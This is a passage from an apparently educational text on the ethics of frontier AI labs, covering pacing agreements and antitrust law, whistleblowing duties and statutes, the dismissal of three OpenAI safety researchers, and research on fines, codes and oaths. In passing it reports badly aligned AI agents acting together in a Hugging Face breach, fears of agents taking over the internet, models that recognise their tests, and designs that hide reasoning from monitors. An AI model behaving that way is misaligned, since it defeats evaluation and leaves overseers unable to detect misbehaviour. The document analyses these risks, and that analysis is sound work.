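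If one lab can't slow the whole industry, it may still have a duty to seek an agreement. Amodei (2026) proposed one in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the time gained, but that models had since improved enough to make a delay useful.

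Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. The commitment is substantive because letting evaluators in exposes a company's mistakes. But it needn't slow the company down much, and Anthropic left the limits on speed to the later steps.

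Critics replied that the plan would suit Anthropic very well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would crush new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together.

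Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The proposal is therefore hard to read as pure self-denial, but the critics' point about motive doesn't show that he is wrong about the policy or the danger. A better test is what rules a company supports when it would have to follow them. Amodei's essay described regulation of every American frontier lab as the most effective way to pace development. But Anthropic's draft bill would have let the government block a model only over an imminent danger, so it would have done little to slow a lab that was merely moving too fast.

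Any agreement would also have to be verifiable. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares pacing with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. The article also describes a formal model of a race between two rivals. In one outcome, both would rather pause but each fears the other won't, so verification could help. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Verification would not be enough in that case, because the sprint ends only when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more.

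American antitrust law raises a further difficulty, because the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs stop work on similar models. Felstead explains how the antitrust risk varies across versions of this scheme.

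| How labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They agree to pause under set conditions | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still serious |
| A statute requires them to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

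The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement between the labs. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a government waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate its case from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling doesn't settle whether there was an unlawful agreement.

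Fear of antitrust law is a good reason for labs to consult legislators before agreeing with each other on limits, but it doesn't excuse them from most other precautions. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to discuss safety, and several antitrust experts noted that authorities already let companies share information about cybersecurity. Antitrust rules also don't prevent a lab from deciding by itself to postpone a launch.

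The law could also limit what a future profession of AI developers puts in its code. The National Society of Professional Engineers once prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that such competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A rule requiring evaluators to repeat any test the model seems to recognise is much safer legally, because it concerns the quality of their work. A rule that no member may help launch a model until every lab has slowed down looks more like the engineers' ban. AI developers could therefore probably set their own standards for competent testing, but they would need legislators to limit the industry's pace.

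## Dissent, confidentiality and whistleblowing

Suppose the researcher reports her three odd runs four days before the launch, and her manager tells her to forget them. She can keep arguing inside the lab or do something that puts her job at greater risk.

| Act | Meaning | What the researcher might do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent | Objecting to people inside the organisation | Take the log to the head of safety or a board member |
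| Refusal | Declining a particular task while keeping the job | Decline to sign the test report |
| Resignation | Leaving in protest, quietly or in public | Quit and post her reasons |
| Leaking | Passing on confidential information without permission, usually in secret | Send the log to a journalist anonymously |
| Whistleblowing | Revealing a serious wrong or danger to someone outside the normal chain of command | Give the log to the state's attorney general |

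An anonymous leak is also whistleblowing if it reveals a serious danger, but not if it reveals only how the lab's next model works. Statutes often define whistleblowing more broadly than philosophers do and protect even an employee who has told only her boss.

### When whistleblowing is a duty

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions in the early 1980s, when he was writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. An employee may go public if she meets the first three conditions, and she must if she meets all five:

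1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
3. Her superior did nothing effective, and she has tried every other channel inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

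The philosopher Michael Davis offered a rival theory in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996). He thought De George's conditions treated the whistleblower like a passer-by who can save someone with little sacrifice, whereas real whistleblowers usually suffer greatly and seldom prevent any harm. For example, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly gave evidence about the O-rings to the official inquiry only after the Challenger astronauts had died.

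Davis argued that the duty to blow the whistle comes from complicity. An employee must reveal what she has learned through her voluntary work for a legitimate organisation if she believes, correctly and with justification, that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. On this account, Boisjoly had to testify because his silence would have helped the company mislead the inquiry.

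The danger in the researcher's case is serious, uncertain and legal, which makes De George's conditions hard to apply. Nobody can say that the model *will* do serious harm, although his first condition could perhaps cover a small chance of a disaster. Three runs out of sixty would not convince an impartial observer that the model is dangerous, only that the test may be unreliable, so she could more easily defend that narrower claim. The third condition is also hard to meet, because she may not get through every channel up to the board in four days.

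Davis's theory doesn't depend on harm. If the executives hear about the three runs and openly decide to accept the risk, they may be making a bad decision without doing serious wrong, and she need not go public. But if the lab tells regulators and customers that the model passed a sound test, it is using her score to deceive them. She is then complicit unless she speaks, even if no criminal ever uses the model. Resigning wouldn't end her complicity, because the lab would still be using the score.

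The contractor who saw the log while repairing the network contributes nothing to the deception, so under Davis's theory he has no duty to report it. That seems wrong if he knows of a danger to thousands of people and nobody else will report it. Complicity explains why the researcher has a stronger duty than the contractor, but we still need De George's concern with preventing harm to explain why the contractor has any duty at all. Neither idea is specific to a profession, since a bakery's bookkeeper can also be complicit in fraud.

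### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the signatories' complaint that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not yet involve illegal conduct.

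The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after such channels had failed. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, which put nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

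American law protects private-sector whistleblowers piecemeal. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover staff of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud. Anthropic's staff may therefore have gained some protection when the company listed its shares in November, but only for reporting fraud of this kind, such as misleading investors about safety tests. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws also protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York is an exception.

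Newer rules partly close the gap.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Federal bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct?** | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes, if the employer fails to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| **Whom does it protect?** | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
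| **Does it protect going to the press?** | No | Yes, as a last resort or in an imminent danger | No |

SB 53 protects the researcher if she reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Its provision on dangers applies only to those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't cover her if she expects an attack on one hospital to kill ten people. An engineer who writes training code and notices the same runs may have no protection, because handling safety risks isn't his job. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

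The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A lab that relies on a test it knows is suspect to launch a model arguably defeats the purpose of its duty to assess risks, even if it has completed all the required documents. But the directive takes effect through the laws of EU member states, so it probably wouldn't help a researcher in San Francisco who loses her job there.

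### The federal bill

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would protect whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, which LawAI considers its most important feature. It would also protect those who report security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art model. Whistleblowers who won their cases would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights, and employers could not force whistleblowers into private arbitration first. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, cites the alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill, which 22 groups endorsed in a letter.

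Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want changes. They object most to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. The researcher would have to show that the danger was real enough and that the lab had not responded appropriately. Her manager's order to forget the runs makes the second point easy to show. If he had told her to repeat one run instead of all three, the lab could claim that it had responded appropriately.

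They also point out that courts disagree about whether lost pay includes shares an employee has not yet earned. Suppose a researcher on $400,000 a year takes 18 months to win her case and earns nothing in the meantime. Twice her lost pay is $1.2 million. If the dismissal also cost her $5 million in future shares, she is still $4.4 million worse off unless the court restores the shares or adds them to her damages. A lab that pays its staff largely in shares can therefore frighten them even when the law protects them.

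The bill protects employees and contractors, but someone who tests a lab's models for an outside organisation may be neither if that organisation works with the lab under an unpaid partnership. The bill also does not clearly protect someone who refuses an unlawful order without reporting it to anyone.

The bill has not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill in late November. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if neither route succeeds by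 early January.

Even if it passes, the bill would protect people who speak up but not require anyone to do so. Legislators could require it, as American states already require teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse. A similar rule for AI evaluators would bring more of their duty into law, which supports the full-capture view. But the researcher would still have to decide whether three odd runs are suspicious enough to report.

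### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been warning colleagues about new model designs that might reason with fewer written steps, which would make misbehavior harder for people to notice. No law prohibits such designs and nobody knows how dangerous they would be, so the risk resembles the one in the invented case.

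The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. Over the summer, Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he talked about the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

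Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same time.

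OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which the company's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The leaders denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

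*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post by Korbak, who wrote that the company told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.

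OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

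Both sides agree that the researchers used Signal chats and disappearing messages. Korbak calls such messages a "basic security best practice", while OpenAI says it had not approved the app and that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. Nobody has publicly established who leaked the design or whether the researchers' campaigning influenced the decision to dismiss them.

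Wiblin thinks the stated reasons for dismissing the researchers were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. The differences are suspicious, but a single investigation can find that different people broke different rules. The timing fits OpenAI's account fairly well, since the researchers had dissented for months and lost their jobs only after the leak. It would also fit if the company used the leak as an opportunity to remove them. Both accounts may be partly true, because a leak investigation will naturally start with staff who talk to outsiders, as these researchers had to for their work.

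On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, urging the company to let outside monitors in and keep its models' reasoning visible. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders agreed that keeping reasoning visible requires a commitment from the whole industry. METR has since hired Greenblatt. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general blamed a culture that "prioritises growth and rapid model development over safety" when he announced his November lawsuit over the breach at Hugging Face. That allegation concerns how OpenAI tested its models, so it is little help in judging the dismissals.

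Korbak says his former colleagues at OpenAI are afraid to raise concerns, but he is in a dispute with the company. OpenAI's leaders say spirited debate happens every day, and they too have a stake in the matter. Anonymous staff surveys would be better evidence. Under the EU's Code of Practice, one sign of a healthy safety culture is that such surveys show staff know the reporting channels and are comfortable using them.

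The legal position is uncertain too. SB 53 may protect the researchers' internal warnings if those warnings concerned a catastrophic risk. The researchers would have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissals, and OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law doesn't protect their conversations with METR or Greenblatt, because neither is a public authority. The federal bill has the same limit.

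### What employers can fairly ask

OpenAI's case for secrecy has some merit. A lab may have spent years developing a new model design, and a rival that learned of it could copy it. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, it told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. A leak can also harm the public, for example if it helps a careless lab build a model that is harder to monitor. Someone who publishes a secret design to warn about it may speed up its adoption.

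Secrecy also protects frank discussion. If engineers expect their doubts to appear in the press, they will stop writing them down, and future evaluators will find less in the log. An employer can therefore fairly require employees to raise concerns through approved channels and discipline those who bypass them.

These reasons don't justify keeping the grounds for a dismissal from the person dismissed. OpenAI could have told Korbak which message broke which rule without telling the public anything. Clear written reasons also benefit an employer that has acted fairly, because staff who don't know why a colleague was dismissed may conclude that it was for dissent.

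Retaliation is usually hard to prove or disprove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. For such cases, Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report to be retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. However, an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a report to make the dismissal harder.

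### What a professional code would have changed

The Association for Computing Machinery's code requires members to report signs of danger. If their leaders do nothing, members may have to blow the whistle, though the code includes a warning that misguided reports can themselves do harm. Members may reveal confidential evidence that someone has broken the law or the code, but only to "appropriate authorities". This rule leaves unclear whether a researcher may discuss an unreleased design with METR.

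A more specific code for AI evaluators could require them to use recorded channels when they work with outside investigators, since investigators need to know who told them what. Such a rule would count against the disappearing messages, but it would also have given Korbak and Balesni notice of what was expected. An employer that objected to ordinary contact with METR would have had to explain why the profession's rule didn't apply.

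A profession could also appoint a panel to hear such disputes in private. The panel could read the messages and OpenAI's policies and publish only its conclusion, which would protect the company's secrets better than a public argument. Like a licensing board, it would struggle to find members independent of the labs. It also couldn't make OpenAI hand over evidence unless a statute or contract gave it that power.

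Three engineers working on the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) system in California worried about its automatic train controls and took their concerns to a board member after managers failed to act. BART dismissed them in March 1972. That October, a control fault sent a train past the end of the line at Fremont. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers later filed a brief in the engineers' lawsuit, arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes a duty to protect the public. The engineers settled before any court ruled on the argument, partly because they had at first lied to their managers about their role in approaching the board member. They received an award from their profession in 1978 but did not get their jobs back.

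### Leaving and acting together

Many researchers who disagree with a lab leave. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had quit OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote an essay in *The New York Times* against the company's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions.

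Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He had worked at both companies and wrote that neither was acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of his claims. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

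Someone who resigns publicly can criticise a company without revealing its secrets, and people have reason to take the criticism seriously because resigning usually costs the person money. But the company also loses an internal critic. The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so those who remain complain less. If Coxon had been the only person at Anthropic with his views, his departure would have made the company less cautious, but Hubinger and Marks could keep arguing from inside.

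Within days of Coxon's post, Amodei and Altman endorsed slowing frontier development. The post may have had some effect, but the July letter on pacing and METR's report on the Hugging Face breach had already come out, so it is hard to say how much the resignation added.

Staff have most power when they act together, because a lab can replace a few researchers more easily than hundreds. Wiblin argues that companies fear being seen by their own staff as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. But in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their collective power to bring back Altman, whom the directors no longer trusted, so collective action doesn't always favour caution or candour.

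Collective refusal has little legal protection in the United States. Labour law protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, but it excludes managers and generally doesn't cover objections that a product endangers outsiders. A lab could probably dismiss a group of evaluators who refused to approve a model, unless another law protected them.

Evaluators could reduce that risk by making their refusal conditional. Suppose a lab has 50 evaluators and could replace up to 10 of them without delaying a launch. Each could sign a pledge not to approve a model that seems to recognise its tests until someone has repeated the tests. A trusted outsider would keep the names secret until 25 people had signed, then reveal them and activate the pledge. Nobody would risk being one of a few objectors, but the signatories would still have to trust one another to keep the pledge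 once the lab knew their names.

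## How rules, codes and oaths change conduct

A pledge among evaluators, a fine or a code of ethics would achieve little unless it changed what people do. Researchers have tested whether such measures change behavior, but mostly on students, parents, paid online participants and bank staff. Frontier AI researchers earn far more than most of these people and may face a decision like the one about the three odd runs only once or twice in a career, so some of the findings apply to them much better than others.

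### The day-care fines

The best-known experiment on fines took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000) recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, for parents who were ten or more minutes late. At the start of the seventeenth week the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

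| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled where parents had to pay for it, and it stayed high after the centres stopped charging.

People usually cite this result as a case of motivational crowding out. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting could now think of themselves as customers buying extra care. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve conscience. The parents' contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Once the fine was introduced, they could infer that a small charge was the worst they would face, and they remembered this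 after the fine ended.

If the fine weakened the parents' guilt, a somewhat larger fine might have weakened it too, but if parents merely learned that the penalty for lateness was small, the centres needed a heavier one. Gneezy and Rustichini think it likely that nobody would come late if the fine were very large. When a French city began to fine late parents at its own day-care centres, lateness fell over the first year. The city had involved parents in planning the fine and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. It also charged more for longer delays and could exclude a child as a last resort. The city did all of this at once, so nobody can tell which measures reduced lateness.

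The parents' situation differed from a lab's in two ways. Staff always noticed a late parent, whereas officials may never hear about three runs in a log. Parents could also try coming a little later each week and see what happened, but executives launch only a few models a year. The point about information still applies to labs, because a company can learn from a law's low maximum fine how little it has to fear from officials.

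### Control and distrust

Employers and regulators can also set a minimum standard and check that people meet it. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, tested how people react to this. In their game, one participant (the agent) received 120 points and chose how many to give up for another (the principal), who gained two points for each. The principal could trust the agent or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

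Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Many of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. On average, principals lost by imposing either of the two lower minimums but gained by imposing the highest, because it forced selfish agents to give more.

This result has not replicated well. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the versions with low and medium minimums three times, with a total of 364 participants. Their results "largely conflict" with the original, and the hidden costs they found were mostly small. These experiments give little reason to expect that an evaluator will test models less carefully because an inspector reads her logs, though she may well dislike it. She may mind less if the same inspection applies to every lab, since it then implies nothing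 about her in particular.

### When incentives help conscience

In a 2008 review of experiments on incentives and moral motives in *Science*, the economist Samuel Bowles argued that an incentive can backfire when it signals distrust or suggests that selfishness is the expected response. It can also gradually teach people to think about their own interests. In an experiment by Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues, Colombian villagers played a game about gathering firewood from a shared forest. When an outside regulator threatened a small fine but seldom inspected anyone, the villagers gathered less at first but became more selfish as the game went on. Villagers who could discuss the problem with each other did better.

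Incentives can also strengthen a moral motive. In 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, Ireland introduced a tax of 15 cents on each plastic shopping bag. Shoppers quickly gave up most of their bags. Bowles contrasted this with the fine in Haifa, which came with no moral message. The Irish tax was too small to matter much to most shoppers, so it seems to have worked partly by reminding them of what they already thought they should do.

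These findings complicate Shavell's comparison of guilt and fines. In the earlier example, the researcher gained 4 points by keeping quiet, lost 5 points to guilt and expected to lose 2 points to a fine. If the fine leaves her guilt unchanged, her total loss is 7 and she speaks up. If it reduces her guilt by 2 points, her total loss is 5, the same as without the fine. If it reduces her guilt by more than 3 points, her total loss is below 4 and she keeps quiet, although she would have spoken up without the fine.

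The executive in that example had 50 points to gain, too much for guilt to stop him. The state therefore risks little by fining him, but it may risk a lot by threatening a researcher whose conscience already restrained her. No experiment has measured how much guilt a fine would remove from either of them. Most of the evidence concerns small payments and people who pay the fine themselves. A fine on a company would affect the researcher's conscience only indirectly, for example if her managers began to treat safety breaches as a normal business expense.

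### Codes of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the effect of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them the code. All participants then chose what to do in 11 short cases, most of them adapted from real dilemmas.

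The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 cases, for students or for professionals. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software kept a car's emissions within legal limits only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

That result is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the code has no effect. In the Volkswagen case, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparison group had also heard that their company valued ethics. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

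Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more than knowing the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would build the software. Students who follow such news may care more about ethics anyway, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind. Still, it suggests that a case people remember may guide them better than a list of principles, and AI developers have had such cases since the summer of 2026.

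The experiment also leaves Davis's argument for codes largely untested. He thinks a code helps engineers because each can expect the others to follow it. McNamara's participants chose alone, about an imaginary company, with no colleagues to disappoint or rely on. The economist David Masclet and colleagues came closer to testing Davis's idea in 2003, with a game in which group members contributed money to a common pot. Players could assign each other points that expressed disapproval but didn't affect anyone's earnings. The points raised contributions, though fines worked better over many rounds. The players could see what everyone else had contributed, but evaluators at different labs often can't see each other's work.

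### Codes that someone enforces

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues, combined more than 30 years of research on how unethical choices at work relate to employees' character, the moral issue they face and the organisation around them. After accounting for other features of the organisation, the researchers found no detectable benefit from merely having a code of conduct, but employees made fewer unethical choices where their employer enforced one.

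This is the result most often quoted in favour of enforcement, but *Good apples in good barrels* notes that only a limited number of studies had examined enforcement. Much of the research also relies on surveys, so it can't easily separate the effects of enforcement from the effects of good management generally. A firm that disciplines people for breaking its code probably also hires and trains them more carefully.

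*Good apples in good barrels* adds that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. If so, enforcing a code may have the largest effect on people who needed little correction. That would be a problem for a rule aimed at reckless executives. It matters less for evaluators, because a conscientious evaluator who is unsure what to do can learn from seeing which lapses her profession takes seriously.

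A code for evaluators would therefore need someone to enforce it, and the usual enforcement methods suit frequent and visible conduct. A bank, for example, can check hundreds of loan files for a missing signature. Nobody can compile a similar record of how evaluators treat models that seem to recognise a test, because such cases are few and each is different. The finding applies best to routine duties, such as keeping complete logs and repeating tests that went wrong.

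### What oaths do

Supporters of oaths hope that a promise will make people behave honestly even when nobody checks. The largest test is *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), by Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues. In it, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in a game and then declared their income for tax, keeping more if they declared too little. Some participants first took one of 21 differently worded oaths, while others took none.

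Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other 11 had no statistically significant effect. So the wording matters, and a profession that wants an oath should test several versions before choosing one.

Smaller experiments show which kinds of dishonesty an oath can reduce.

- *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* combined seven studies and found a small effect. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise have cheated, about 25 would do so after an oath. Among participants who had also committed themselves to a partner, the decrease was not statistically significant.
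- *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* found that 41% of future managers' messages were dishonest after an oath, compared with 56% without one, though a difference that large could be chance. The oath did more to prevent selfish lies than lies that benefited the listener too.
- In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, an oath made online workers much less likely to report the highest possible winnings. It had a negligible effect on how many of them shirked.

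The last two findings matter most for the researcher. If she leaves out the three runs, she does it partly to spare her colleagues a delay, and it may feel more like a favour to the people reading her report than a selfish lie. Her duty also includes looking for problems, and an oath that stops people from lying may not make them work harder, since an evaluator could keep it without ever opening the log files.

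A much-cited 2012 paper claimed that people fill in forms more truthfully if they sign a declaration at the top rather than the bottom. Larger experiments by the same researchers later failed to reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs that someone had fabricated the data in one of its studies. Newer experiments on oaths are larger and more careful, but they measure what people do minutes after taking an oath, whereas a doctor or an engineer may have sworn one decades ago.

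### The Dutch bankers' oath

After the financial crisis, the Netherlands introduced an oath for its banking industry. From 2013 the government required senior bankers to swear that they would act with integrity, and it later extended the oath to other staff. A banker who breaks it can face disciplinary proceedings. In 2016 two Dutch professors, Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers, interviewed about 800 bankers. Two thirds of the staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it, according to DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). Loonen thought they didn't realise what they were getting into. How bankers feel about the oath is a poor guide to how they behave, though, because people who say an oath means nothing to them may still act on it.

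Five years after the general introduction of the banker's oath, Weitzel and Kirchler (2023), in *The Banker's oath and financial advice*, sent 51 professional auditors, posing as customers, to 201 Dutch bank branches. The auditors said they wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and were thinking of taking out a loan, which set the customer's interests against the bank's. Some of them reminded the adviser of the oath, directly or indirectly. Advisers who heard a direct reference to it were less likely to put the bank's interests first.

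This is better evidence than a laboratory game, because the advisers were doing their normal jobs and didn't know anyone was studying them. But all of them had already sworn the oath, so the experiment shows the effect of a reminder and can't show what Dutch bankers would have done if they had never sworn it. The reminder's effect also suggests that the oath alone was not enough.

For AI evaluators, the findings suggest that a statement signed with each test report would work better than a ceremony at the start of a career. Days before a launch, an evaluator would have to confirm that she had told the executives about everything that made her doubt the model's score. A customer can remind a banker of the oath, but the people a dangerous model might harm are not there to remind the evaluator, so someone else would have to. The statement might become a formality if she signed one every week,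 so it is better suited to rare decisions.

### Whether an industry can corrupt its staff

An occupation may be able to worsen its members' behaviour as well as improve it. In 2014 the economists Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal published an experiment with employees of a large international bank. Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which outcomes would earn money. Some had first answered questions about their job and others about their leisure time.

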